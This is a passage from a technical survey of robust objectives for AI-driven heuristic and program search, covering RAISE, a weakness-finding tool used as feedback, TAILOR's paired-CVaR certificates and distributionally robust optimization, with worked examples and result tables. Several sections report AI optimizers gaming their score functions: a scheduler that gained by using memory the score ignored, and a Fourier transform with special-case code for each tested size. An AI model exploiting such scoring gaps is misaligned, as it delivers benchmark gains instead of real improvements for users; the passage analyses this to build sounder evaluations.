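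RAISE's lead over Best Fit depends heavily on ε. The average waste was 2.86% with an ε of 0.001, 1.67% with 0.002, 2.02% with 0.005 and 1.93% with 0.010. Only an ε of 0.002 clearly beat Best Fit. Because 1.67% is the best of four results on the test distributions, it probably overstates RAISE's performance somewhat. A user would also have to choose ε without seeing those distributions. RAISE beat Best Fit at every bin capacity with 5,000 or 10,000 items, but Best Fit was better at three of the four capacities with 1,000 items.

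The benefit was much smaller in other tasks. In job-shop scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE did at most 1.2% better than EoH and was slightly worse with 15 vehicles. EoH's performance had not dropped sharply under changed conditions in these tasks, so RAISE had less room to improve on it. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* retested RAISE on scheduling GPU requests and found that its heuristics still did worse than the baseline on 7.4% of held-out request streams.

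#### When the inner loop does harm

Liu, Figalli and colleagues removed parts of RAISE one at a time and measured the average waste over all five distributions, three problem sizes and four bin capacities.

| Version | Average waste |
|---|---|
| Full RAISE | 1.95% |
| No limit on distance | 2.01% |
| No inner search | 3.60% |
| No basic shapes, only random changes to the distribution | 3.98% |
| Basic shapes, but no projection onto the ball | 5.96% |

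Two versions with an inner search did worse than the version without one. So a badly designed search can be worse than none, because the outer loop optimizes for the scenarios it is given, which reduces performance in ordinary conditions. Liu, Figalli and colleagues explain the 5.96% this way, saying that without the projection, the search found extreme distributions and the heuristics adapted to them.

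The explanation does not fit the whole table, because the version with no limit on distance should have had the same problem, yet it was almost as good as full RAISE. Luck may account for some of the differences. Removing the inner search should make RAISE an ordinary heuristic search, much like EoH, but EoH wasted more than 5% on average over the same range of problems, compared with 3.60% for RAISE without the inner search. If two similar methods can differ by well over a percentage point, the table is good evidence that the details of the inner loop matter, but weak evidence about which details matter most.

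### Using a weakness finder as feedback

The tool that found 49 weaknesses in finished programs can also run as the inner loop of the optimization. Zhou and colleagues tested this with AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same five tasks. They first tried an approach that needs much less computation: describing the four kinds of weakness in the prompt and asking the model to avoid them. All five final programs still had at least one kind of weakness, and all four kinds appeared across the five programs.

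In the second approach, the tool ran 100 search iterations on every candidate program to find workloads on which the candidate did worse than the human-written original. If it found one, the candidate received a penalty of −100, and the model received the workload and the type of weakness. The size of the penalty has to suit the scale of the scores. In transaction scheduling, where scores are in the thousands, subtracting 100 would leave many weak programs ahead of the original, so it is safer to give weak programs a fixed score below that of any valid program.

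| Task | Original | AdaEvolve | With warnings | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs (Prism) | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Balancing experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Ordering table rows | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Data transfer cost (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

When the tool was used during optimization, the final programs had no weaknesses that it could find, but most of the gains shrank. The improvement over the original fell from 19.9% to zero on Prism and from 49.8% to 3.9% in transaction scheduling. The warnings had also lowered both scores, but they had not made the programs safe.

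Some of the lost improvement had come from using more memory. According to Zhou and colleagues, the memory use of AdaEvolve's transaction scheduler grows with the square of the number of transactions, while the original scheduler's grows linearly. The score function ignored memory, so the program could store many partial schedules to find a better one. It could no longer do this once the tool penalized heavy memory use.

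The rule was also strict, because a single bad workload, however rare, was enough for a penalty. In the running example, each design is worse than each of the others in at least one scenario. Under such a rule, the first design would never be replaced, even if that design were R and M had a better average. This may be partly why Prism went back to the original's score. A tester who knows roughly how often each workload occurs could allow small or rare regressions.

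Removing weaknesses does not always lower the score. In expert balancing, the score rose from 0.141 to 0.153. The failing workloads may have helped the model improve the program in general, or this may just have been a luckier run.

The programs were optimized and tested with the same tool, so the clean result is weaker evidence than it appears. AdaEvolve had many chances to find programs that pass this particular search. A different search, or workloads outside the ranges the tool allows, could still expose failures. A fairer test would use a tool that was not used in the optimization.

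## Tail averages measured against a baseline

Rejecting every program that performs badly on even one workload can lose most of an AI optimizer's gains, but averaging over all workloads can hide severe failures. A tail average is a compromise that scores a design by its average performance over the worst 5% or 10% of use, so a bad scenario counts for more if it is common or very severe.

### Percentiles and CVaR

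The 95th percentile of a design's cost is the lowest number that the cost does not exceed in at least 95% of use. Banks call it value at risk. For design S in the running example it is 30, because S costs 30 or less in 98% of use. It would still be 30 if S cost 8,000 in scenario 4 instead of 80.

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that ignoring the size of losses beyond a percentile can be an advantage when there is little reliable data on extreme cases, because bad estimates of those cases cannot distort the percentile. It can also hide serious risks. A trader who sells certain options collects a small fee almost every time but very rarely suffers an enormous loss, which the percentile leaves out. Similarly, if a design search uses a 95th percentile as its score, the optimizer can make the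 worst 5% of scenarios much worse in exchange for a small gain in the others.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst stated fraction of use. For S and the worst 5%, scenario 4 fills two of the five percentage points, and the other three come from scenario 3:

(0.02 × 80 + 0.03 × 30) / 0.05 = 50.

If S cost 8,000 in scenario 4, this average would rise to 3,218.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) describes a portfolio of Japanese shares and options that had a 95% chance of gaining at least a certain amount in a day. Its average loss in the other 5% of cases was almost six times that amount, so the 95% figure alone makes the portfolio look safer than it was.

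The table applies percentiles and tail averages to the running example.

| Score | S | M | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all use | 14.20 | 13.04 | 15.12 | M |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 18.40 | 14.08 | 15.24 | M |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 40.0 | 20.4 | 16.2 | R |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 50.0 | 22.8 | 16.4 | R |
| Highest cost | 80 | 30 | 17 | R |
| 90th percentile | 16 | 13 | 15 | M |
| 95th percentile | 30 | 18 | 16 | R |

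As the fraction shrinks, CVaR moves from the ordinary average to the worst case, and the choice changes from M to R when the fraction falls below about 31%. Someone has to choose that fraction, just as they would an uncertainty set. Using the 90th percentile instead leads to M, because scenarios 3 and 4 don't affect it.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to calculate CVaR without sorting the costs. For a tail fraction q, it is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

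t + (1/q) · average of max(c − t, 0).

For S and q = 0.05, the formula gives 64 at t = 16, 50 at t = 30 and 80 at t = 80. The minimum is at t = 30, so the calculation gives both the 95th percentile, 30, and the tail average, 50. The formula is most useful for designs that consist of adjustable numbers. If the costs are linear in those numbers, a solver can choose them and t together in a linear program, whereas a percentile can have many local minima. An AI optimizer that writes programs can't use this structure, but its score function can sort the measured costs and average the highest.

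A tail average is harder to estimate than an ordinary one because it uses so little of the data. The worst 5% of 50 scenarios is only two and a half scenarios. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, found that CVaR estimates from small samples tend to be too low and that optimization makes the error worse. In one simulated market with rare, very large losses, they optimized portfolios on 50 months of data. The measured CVaR of these portfolios was between 11% and 50% of the investment per month, but the true values were between 27% and 106%. A low tail average measured during a search therefore doesn't prove that the true tail average is low.

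### Paired differences

A high cost in the tail may also reflect a hard scenario instead of a poor design. Regret corrects for this, but it requires the lowest achievable cost in every scenario, which is usually unknown. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi and colleagues replace that unknown cost with the cost of an existing heuristic. Their system, TAILOR, runs the new design x and the baseline b in the same scenario and records the paired difference

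Δ(s) = c(x,s) − c(b,s).

Δ is negative when x does better than the baseline and positive when it does worse. TAILOR then scores x by the CVaR of Δ over the 5% of scenarios in which x compares worst with the baseline.

If M replaces R in the running example, the differences Δ in the four scenarios are −3, −2, 2 and 13, with an average of −2.08. Over the worst 10% of use, however, the average is (0.02 × 13 + 0.08 × 2) / 0.1 = 4.2, so M does worse than R there. The 90th percentile of Δ is −2, which would make M look like an improvement even if M cost 3,000 in scenario 4.

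A negative paired CVaR is a strict requirement. The average of the worst 5% of differences is negative only if the new design beats the baseline in at least 95% of use and the improvements within that worst 5% outweigh any regressions.

### What a negative paired CVaR proves

A negative paired CVaR is a strict requirement, but meeting it guarantees two improvements over the baseline. The first is a better average. The average of all the differences can't be higher than the average of the worst 5%, so it must also be negative.

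The second concerns the optimality gap, which is regret relative to the lowest possible cost c*(s):

gap(x,s) = c(x,s) − c*(s) = gap(b,s) + Δ(s).

Take the 5% of scenarios in which x has its largest gaps. Over these scenarios, the baseline's average gap is no higher than its average over its own worst 5%, and the average Δ is no higher than the average of the worst 5% of differences. Adding the two gives

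CVaR(gap of x) ≤ CVaR(gap of b) + CVaR(Δ).

If CVaR(Δ) is negative, the average gap in x's worst 5% of cases is smaller than the average gap in the baseline's own worst 5%. Δ doesn't depend on c*(s), so there is no need to calculate c*(s).

This guarantee doesn't hold for percentiles. Suppose the baseline's gap is 10 in 4% of scenarios and 1 in the rest. A new design adds 10 to the gap in a different 4% of scenarios and reduces it by 0.5 everywhere else. The 95th percentile of Δ is −0.5, which looks like an improvement. But the new design has a large gap in 8% of scenarios instead of 4%, and the 95th percentile of the gap rises from 1 to 9.5.

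Passing the CVaR test guarantees that a design is better, but a better design can still fail the test. For example, replacing S with M lowers the average cost from 14.20 to 13.04. If the optimum in each scenario is the lowest of the three costs, the average gap from the optimum over the worst 10% also falls, from 23.8 to 4.2. Yet the paired CVaR is +2, because M is slower than S by 2 in scenario 1, which makes up 70% of use.

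Karimi and colleagues measured how conservative the bound is on 28,000 server-placement problems small enough to solve to optimality. The baseline's tail gap, its average gap in the worst 5% of problems, was 2,173. Five TAILOR heuristics had paired CVaRs between −6.3 and −27.7, but they reduced the tail gap by 1,685 to 2,157. The guaranteed improvement was much smaller than the actual one because the worst paired differences and the worst gaps occurred mostly in different problems.

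Certificates against successive baselines can be chained. If design A passes against the baseline and design B passes against A, then B is also better than the baseline, provided the distribution and the tail fraction stay the same. But if two designs both pass against the same baseline, finding out which is better still requires comparing them directly.

### From feasibility check to certificate

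Before searching, TAILOR checks whether a certificate is possible. If the baseline is already optimal in 5% of scenarios or more, no replacement can beat it in those scenarios, so the average of the worst 5% of differences cannot be negative.

The check uses a lower bound on the optimal cost, which is often easy to calculate. For example, when virtual machines are packed onto physical ones, dividing the total demand by the capacity of one physical machine and rounding up gives a lower bound on the number needed. Whenever the baseline's cost equals the bound, the baseline is optimal. TAILOR measures how often this happens in a sample of workloads and stops if the share exceeds 5% with high confidence. In a task that assigned jobs to identical machines so that the last job would finish early, the baseline matched the bound on 35.5% of workloads. TAILOR therefore ruled out the certificate, although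 another human-designed method could still improve the average.

If S, M and R were the only possible designs, the check at the 10% level would rule out every replacement in the running example. S is the best choice in scenario 1, M in scenario 2, and R in scenarios 3 and 4, and each design's scenarios make up at least 10% of use.

If the check does not rule out a certificate, the search begins. A coding agent writes a heuristic, TAILOR runs it and the baseline on training workloads, and the agent receives the CVaR of Δ as its score. The main experiments used Claude Opus 5 with Engram, in which successive agent sessions build on earlier programs.

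The last step is a statistical test of the finished heuristic on fresh workloads, about 28,000 per task. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution in a random sample can differ from the true one. With n workloads and an accepted failure probability β, the margin is

ε = √( ln(1/β) / (2n) ).

For n = 28,000 and β = 0.01, ε is 0.0091. With 99% confidence, every true percentile is then at most the sample percentile 0.91 points higher, so the true 95th percentile is at most the sample's 95.91th. The worst 0.91% of use might be missing from the sample entirely. For that share, TAILOR assumes the largest regression the heuristic could possibly cause, M_max. The upper bound on the paired CVaR for a tail fraction q is

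U = ( (q − ε) · A + ε · M_max ) / q,

where A is the average of the worst q − ε of the differences in the sample. With q = 0.05, this is about 0.82A + 0.18M_max. TAILOR issues a certificate if U is negative, so the observed improvement in the tail has to be more than 22% of the largest possible regression.

M_max must come from an analysis of the program and the permitted workloads, because workloads outside a sample could produce larger regressions than any in it. When all the data are available at the start, a program can avoid this difficulty by also running the baseline and returning the better solution. It then never does worse than the baseline, so M_max is zero. A program that must make irreversible decisions as requests arrive cannot do this.

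### Admitting requests to a GPU

The clearest comparison of objectives comes from a task based on requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Requests to language models arrive one at a time, and each has a value and needs some of the limited capacity of a batch on a GPU. A policy must accept or reject each request without knowing how many more will come. The goal is to maximize the total value accepted. The baseline is first come, first served.

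Karimi and colleagues ran five searches with each objective on two days of requests, then tested the resulting policies on five later days. The table gives averages over the five searches. Gains and losses are percentages of the baseline's average value, and the last column covers the 5% of streams where a policy did worst relative to the baseline.

| Score used in the search | Average gain | Streams with regressions | Worst 5% of streams |
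|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 25.7% | 6.4% | 7.4% worse |
| Mean Δ | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Mean Δ, plus a search for hard streams | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| 95th percentile of cost | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% better |
| 95th percentile of Δ | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| 99th percentile of Δ | 8.7% | under 0.01% | 4.6% better |
| CVaR of Δ | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
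| None (human-designed policy) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% better |

The policies optimized for the mean rejected low-value requests to keep room for more valuable ones. This worked well on long streams, but short streams often ended before the better requests arrived, leaving part of the batch empty. The policies optimized for paired CVaR limited how many requests they rejected early on. The human-designed policy uses a similar rule, but the agent apparently arrived at its own independently.

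Training on harder streams did not solve the problem. RAISE, from Liu and colleagues, was at a disadvantage in this test because it changed request values but not stream lengths, and length was the deciding factor. The other search for hard streams did vary length, but its policies had even more regressions. Both methods ranked policies by mean score, so large gains on long streams could still outweigh losses on short ones.

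The first two rows show roughly how much luck affects these results. Minimizing the mean cost and minimizing the mean Δ are the same goal, because the baseline's cost does not depend on the new policy. Yet the average gains differed by four percentage points, and single searches varied much more, with standard deviations of 21 and 17 points. With only five searches each, CVaR's advantage over the 95th percentile of Δ in the worst 5% of streams (6.0% against 4.1%) is therefore uncertain. CVaR was more consistent, though, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points in its average gain, compared with 6.9 for the percentile.

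The difference between the mean and tail objectives is much larger than this, and so is the reduction in average gain, from 29.8% to 12.3%. An operator who cares only about total value over many streams should prefer the policies with regressions.

### When the average improves too

In two other tasks, optimizing the tail did not reduce the average gain. One task was to place virtual machines from Azure records, arriving one at a time, on as few physical machines as possible. The baseline puts each virtual machine on the physical machine that would have the least space left. Heuristics optimized for paired CVaR reduced the average number of physical machines by 8.54%, a gain 14% larger than that from optimizing the mean. Over the worst 5% of workloads, they saved 4.92%, compared with 3.93% for heuristics optimized for the mean and 3.04% for those optimized for the 95th percentile of Δ.

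The other task was to choose server locations that keep the total distance to clients low. Heuristics optimized for paired CVaR had an average gain of 7.84%, compared with 4.71% for those optimized for the mean. In the worst 5% of cases, the paired CVaR heuristics were 0.57% better than the baseline, while the others were 0.65% worse.

The searches for the best mean must have missed the best design or overfitted their training workloads, because a perfect search would have found a design at least as good on average as any other. Paired CVaR's feedback about the worst cases may have helped the agent find better ideas, but with five searches per objective, luck may also have contributed.

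Karimi and colleagues also tested whether worst-case feedback from small problems was enough. They used MetaEase, the tool from *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, to find the largest optimality gap on problems small enough to solve exactly, and gave the agent that gap as its score. When they tested the heuristics on larger problems, good performance on the worst small problem evidently did not always carry over. In network traffic routing, the MetaEase feedback worked about as well as paired CVaR. In a matching task, where a program must accept or reject weighted connections as they arrive, it led to substantial tail regressions, while paired CVaR improved the tail. In a packing task where items arrive one at a time, the heuristics designed with MetaEase feedback did worse than the baseline on 11% of workloads, compared with 0.08% for paired CVaR.

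### Which runs earned a certificate

Of 35 searches with paired CVaR, 24 ended with a certificate.

| Task | Baseline | Certified runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU requests | First come, first served | 5 of 5 |
| Azure virtual machines | Fill the fullest machine | 5 of 5 |
| Packing by two resources, all items known | First machine with room | 5 of 5 |
| Network traffic | Shortest paths | 4 of 5 |
| Server placement | Add the best location one at a time | 3 of 5 |
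| Weighted matching | Accept whenever possible | 2 of 5 |
| Packing by two resources, items arriving one at a time | First machine with room | 0 of 5 |

A good heuristic can still lack a certificate. All five server-placement heuristics had negative paired CVaRs on the test workloads. Three of them also ran the baseline and kept the better solution, so their M_max was zero. The other two had no such safeguard, and the only available limit on their regressions was the cost of the worst possible placement, 134,000, which was too large for any improvement on the test workloads to offset.

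The failure on the last task in the table is more serious. The heuristics improved the average, but none earned a certificate, and two of the five fell back on the baseline. Changing the language model, the objective or the search method did not help. The task had passed the feasibility check because the baseline matched the lower bound on only about 0.03% of workloads. But that bound is for a packer that knows all the items in advance. A program that sees them one at a time may be unable to get close to it, so a task can pass the check even if no such program could earn a certificate.

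Results depended heavily on the model's ability. In a separate comparison, Karimi and colleagues gave the same paired-CVaR feedback to three models in five search systems. None of the 150 runs with GPT-4o-mini produced a certificate. With the stronger models, the choice of search system made less difference. Among the four systems built on coding agents, tail improvements differed by 17% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 6% with Opus 5.

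### Conditions on the certificate

The 99% confidence applies to one finished heuristic, and testing several raises the risk of a wrong certificate.

The certificate is also valid only for the distribution that supplied the test workloads. Suppose a new design is better than the baseline by 1 in 99% of use and worse by 3 in the other 1%. Its paired CVaR over the worst 5% is −0.2, so it could pass with enough data. If the bad scenario becomes twice as common, the paired CVaR rises to +0.6 and the design no longer qualifies. The design's average advantage is less sensitive to such changes. If the paired CVaR over the worst 5% is negative, the design stays better than the baseline on average as long as no scenario becomes more than 20 times as common. Here, it is still better by 0.2 on average when the bad scenario makes up 20% of use.

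Quantities outside the score remain unprotected. In the server-placement task, TAILOR rejected any heuristic whose running time on the training workloads exceeded 5 milliseconds or 2.5 times the baseline's median, whichever was longer. On new workloads, most of the heuristics took longer than 5 milliseconds, including some with large tail improvements. Karimi and colleagues suggest adding running time to the score. A fallback to the baseline makes long running times harder to avoid, because the program has to calculate two solutions before returning the better one.

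## Distributionally robust objectives

A tail average gives extra weight to bad scenarios, but it still relies on the frequencies in the test, and these can change once a design is in use. A distributionally robust objective treats the frequencies as uncertain too. The designer chooses a set Q of probability distributions over scenarios, the ambiguity set, and scores each design by its highest average cost under any of them:

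J(x) = max Σ q(s) · c(x,s), over all distributions q in Q.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means finding the design with the lowest J. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a framework that includes both average and worst-case optimization. If Q contains a single distribution, J is the ordinary average. If Q contains every distribution over an uncertainty set U, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst scenario in U, and J is the minimax score.

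The idea goes back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 calculated how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) notes that a set defined by mean and variance always includes some implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share both. Later researchers therefore often start from an observed distribution p and let Q contain every distribution within a given distance of p, called the radius.

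### Changing the frequencies of known scenarios

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With a radius of δ, at most a share δ of use can move between scenarios. The worst case for a design moves this share from its cheapest scenario to its most expensive one. In the running example, the worst-case expected cost is 14.2 + 70δ for S, 13.04 + 18δ for M and 15.12 + 2δ for R, for δ up to 0.7, the share of scenario 1.

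| δ | S | M | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.20 | 13.04 | 15.12 | M |
| 0.05 | 17.70 | 13.94 | 15.22 | M |
| 0.10 | 21.20 | 14.84 | 15.32 | M |
| 0.13 | 23.30 | 15.38 | 15.38 | M or R |
| 0.20 | 28.20 | 16.64 | 15.52 | R |

M is the best design up to δ = 0.13, and R is best above that. In the general formula given by Kuhn and colleagues, this score is δ times the highest cost plus (1 − δ) times the CVaR over the worst 1 − δ of use. For S at δ = 0.1, the score is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 14.67 = 21.2.

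Other distances penalize large relative changes more heavily. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is Σ q(s) · ln(q(s)/p(s)). With a radius of ρ, the maximum over all these distributions equals a minimum over a single number η:

J(x) = min [ ηρ + η · ln( Σ p(s) · e^(c(x,s)/η) ) ], over all η > 0.

This dual form replaces the limit on the divergence with a penalty η per unit of divergence. For a given η, the worst distribution multiplies each p(s) by a factor proportional to e^(c(x,s)/η), and the lowest total over all η equals the original maximum. For M and ρ = 0.05, the minimum is 14.16, at η ≈ 13. The worst distribution raises scenario 4 from 2% to about 7% of use and scenario 3 from 8% to 11%. S scores 18.43 and R scores 15.26, so M is the best choice at this ρ and remains so until ρ reaches about 0.18.

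With the Pearson χ² divergence, Σ (q(s) − p(s))²/p(s), the worst average is at most μ(x) + √ρ · σ(x), which is the mean-variance score from robust parameter design with λ = √ρ. The worst average equals this bound unless reaching it would require a negative probability. Because of that exception, the worst average avoids a flaw of the mean-variance score. Lowering R's cost in scenario 4 from 17 to 5 worsened its mean-variance score, but it improves the exact worst average with ρ = 1, from 15.50 to 15.35. Lowering a cost cannot raise the average under any distribution, so it cannot worsen a distributionally robust score.

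CVaR over the worst 5% of use is also a special case, in which Q contains every distribution that makes no scenario more than 20 times as common as it is in p. The worst of these distributions for S raises scenario 4 to 40% and gives scenario 3 the other 60%, so the average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50, which is the CVaR of S. The 20-fold limit for designs with a negative paired CVaR comes from this definition of Q.

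Most of these sets cannot account for a scenario to which p gives zero probability. If a sample misses scenario 4, no finite Kullback–Leibler or Pearson χ² radius is large enough to include it. Total variation has a restricted version, which also excludes unseen scenarios, and an unrestricted version, which can move probability to scenario 4 if the designer has listed it as possible. On a sample with only scenarios 1 to 3, in their usual proportions, the restricted version selects M until δ reaches 0.48, while the unrestricted version switches to R at 0.15.

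### Moving probability to new scenarios

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar scenarios are. If two distributions are two piles of sand, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it travels. A given radius therefore allows a large share of use to change slightly or a small share to change a lot. The dual form is

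J(x) = min [ ηρ + Σ p(s) · max( c(x,s′) − η · d(s,s′) ) ], over all η ≥ 0,

where the inner maximum is over every possible scenario s′, including ones that nobody has observed, and η is the price of moving one unit of probability by one unit of distance.

Suppose scenarios 1 to 4 are increasing levels of server load, each one unit from the next. For M with ρ = 0.24, the best price is 8.5. At that price, staying put is the worst option from scenarios 1 and 4 (costs of 12 and 30), while moving from scenario 3 to scenario 4 yields 30 − 8.5 = 21.5. From scenario 2, staying and moving to scenario 4 both yield 13. The total is

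8.5 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 12 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.08 × 21.5 + 0.02 × 30 = 15.36.

R also scores 15.36 at this radius, so M is better below 0.24 and R is better above it. The worst distribution for M moves all of scenario 3's probability and 8 percentage points of scenario 2's to scenario 4. It could put probability on scenario 4 even if the sample had missed that scenario, because scenario 4 is only one unit from scenario 3.

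If a design's cost can rise by at most L per unit of distance, J is at most its average cost plus Lρ. Kuhn and colleagues show that this bound is exact when the cost is a convex function and scenarios can be any lists of numbers. Robustness then means penalizing steep increases in cost. This shortcut rarely works for programs, because a single branch can make the cost jump between neighbouring inputs. The score function must instead search for the inner maximum around every observed scenario, and it underestimates J if it misses the worst neighbour.

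A variant limits how far each scenario may move instead of the total work:

J(x) = Σ p(s) · max c(x,s′), over all s′ within a distance ρ of s.

This objective averages the worst cost near each observed scenario and corresponds to adversarial training of neural networks. RAISE's objective is similar, but it takes the highest cost over all the neighbourhoods instead of the average. Liu and colleagues call RAISE an engineering approximation rather than a formal solution to DRO.

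### Groups of scenarios

A designer may know which kinds of use could become more common without knowing by how much. In group DRO, the designer sorts the scenarios into groups and scores a design by its average loss in the group where it does worst. This protects against any change in the shares of the groups, but not against changes within a group. Group DRO needs no radius, but the choice of groups matters as much as the choice of radius does in methods that use one.

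| Groups | S | M | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 16.2 | R |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 15.3 | M |

In the second grouping, scenario 4 shares a group with the much more common scenario 1, which hides most of its cost.

The best-known test of group DRO exposed a different problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained large neural networks to minimize the loss of the worst group, and found that this alone did not work because the networks could fit all the training data perfectly. When the average training loss is close to zero, so is every group's loss, which leaves nothing for the objective to correct. The poor results came from groups where the networks did well on the training examples but badly on new ones.

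Group DRO worked once the researchers regularized the network much more strongly than usual, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy remained high. Strong regularization was necessary for good accuracy in the worst group but not for good average accuracy.

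The same thing can happen in a program search. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform had a fast routine for each of the three tested sizes, so any reweighting of those sizes would probably still have favoured it. A distributionally robust score needs either so many scenarios that no program can have a separate routine for each, or a limit on special-case code. Nobody seems to have tested which form of regularization works best for programs.

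### Choosing the radius

One way to choose the radius is to make Q large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, J(x) is then an upper bound on the true average cost of every design at once. The guarantee therefore covers the design the optimizer chooses, no matter how many designs it has tried or how much feedback it has received.

With four scenarios, there are 14 events whose probability could be wrong (every combination of scenarios except none and all). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each gives a total variation radius of

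δ = √( ln(14/β) / (2N) )

for N independent draws and confidence 1 − β. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.24 for 50 draws and 0.05 for 1,000. If the sample matches the true shares, 167 draws are enough to bring δ below 0.13, so the objective selects R with fewer draws and M with more.

For K possible scenarios, there are at most 2^K events. The average cost of a design can then exceed its measured average by at most

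B · √( (K · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ),

where B is the range of possible costs. This is Gallego's formula for adaptive search with K in place of k + 1, so the number of possible scenarios takes over the role of the number of bits of feedback. The new formula is better for a short list of scenarios and a talkative score function. It is much worse for a long list. With 10,000 possible scenarios, a radius of 0.1 takes about 350,000 draws.

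The Wasserstein distance works without a finite list but has a similar problem. If scenarios have d > 2 uncertain quantities, the guaranteed radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten quantities. Kuhn and colleagues also describe less cautious choices for well-behaved problems. If the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, its effect stays about as large as the sampling error. If it shrinks faster, the robust objective soon behaves like the ordinary average, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ambiguity set starts to matter more than the data.

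All of these rules cover only sampling error. They assume the future will have the same distribution as the past, which is often the assumption a designer doubts most. Past changes in the distribution are a better guide to future changes. Suppose an earlier month had shares of 60%, 22%, 12% and 6% for the four scenarios. The total variation distance from the current shares is 0.10, and a designer who expects another change of that size would choose M. Comparing many pairs of months would show how often larger changes occur, though a new customer or product could still cause an unprecedented change.

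A designer can also run the search with several radii and compare the results on validation scenarios. These should come from a later period or a different source, because scenarios from the original distribution give little reason to prefer a larger radius. In the RAISE results, each of the four radii produced the lowest waste on at least one of the five test distributions. The smallest was best for lognormal item sizes (0.82%, compared with 2.06% for the largest), while the largest was best for uniform sizes (1.67%, compared with 3.81% for the smallest). Some of these differences may be due to chance, but choosing a radius using only one type of change could clearly have led to the wrong choice for the others.

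If the radius is too small, the score leaves out changes that will happen. With δ = 0.05, the objective selects M, whose average cost could reach 16.64 if 20% of use shifted to scenario 4. If the radius is too large, the objective becomes a worst-case objective and the data hardly affect the choice. In one portfolio problem that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the best choice for an extremely large Wasserstein radius is to divide the money equally among all assets, whatever their past returns.

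### Use in AI-driven search

Once a design has run in a list of scenarios, its worst average over one of the reweighting sets is easy to calculate, so an AI optimizer can use the exact value as its score. But no language-model optimizer can guarantee that it has found the program with the lowest J, so in this sense all current systems solve the full problem only approximately. They also differ in how closely their scores match a distributionally robust objective.

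*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses such an objective to search for prompts. The method defines an f-divergence ball, a type of set that includes the Kullback–Leibler and χ² sets, around the distribution of evaluation examples. It then searches for the prompt with the best worst-case average over that ball, using Bayesian optimization, which predicts from earlier results which untested prompts are promising. Li tested the method on rewriting text in a formal style, debugging code and translation. The search targets the full objective, but Bayesian optimization does not guarantee the best prompt, and a ball that only reweights the evaluation examples adds no new kinds of question.

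TAILOR's paired CVaR, which is computed on differences from a baseline, is also an exact distributionally robust score. Karimi and colleagues report that in the six tasks where TAILOR obtained certificates, its heuristics also beat known human-designed robust methods in the tail, with similar or better average gains. This is the strongest evidence so far for a distributionally robust objective in program search, although it covers only the CVaR set. Wasserstein objectives remain largely untested in program search, and RAISE comes closest to testing one.

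Other recent work uses DRO to train language models instead of having them search for designs. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to reasoning. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler sets to train models on preference data. It calls the direct minimax problem computationally challenging, partly because all the data come from the nominal distribution, so it uses approximations. Design searches are often less limited by their data, because a score function with a simulator can generate scenarios missing from the data.

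## What robustness costs in performance and computation

A simulator can generate as many scenarios as a designer wants, but each one adds computing time to the search, and a design that handles them all may be slower in the most common one. The designer runs the search only once, but users would face that slowdown every time the finished design runs in the common scenario.

### The performance account

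Scores usually get worse when a designer switches to a robust objective, but this change is a poor measure of what users lose. Suppose the score function in the running example tests only scenario 1. Replacing S with M then worsens the score by 20%, from 10 to 12, but users gain because the true average improves from 14.20 to 13.04. Replacing M with R involves a trade-off, because it worsens the true average by 2.08 but lowers the highest cost from 30 to 17.

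A tester can tell the two cases apart by running both designs in fresh scenarios, weighted by how often they occur in use. If the ordinary design still performs better, the difference is the performance given up for robustness. If its lead disappears, the ordinary design was overfitted, and optimizing for robustness lost nothing of value.

In admitting requests to a GPU, there was a trade-off between robustness and average performance. When Karimi and colleagues tested policies on days not used in the search, those optimized for paired CVaR had an average gain 17.5 percentage points lower than those optimized for the mean. By contrast, removing the shortcut from the key-value store that used integer keys directly as addresses lowers its benchmark score but does not reduce performance for users with text keys. For virtual machines and server placement, the robust objective even led to better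 averages.

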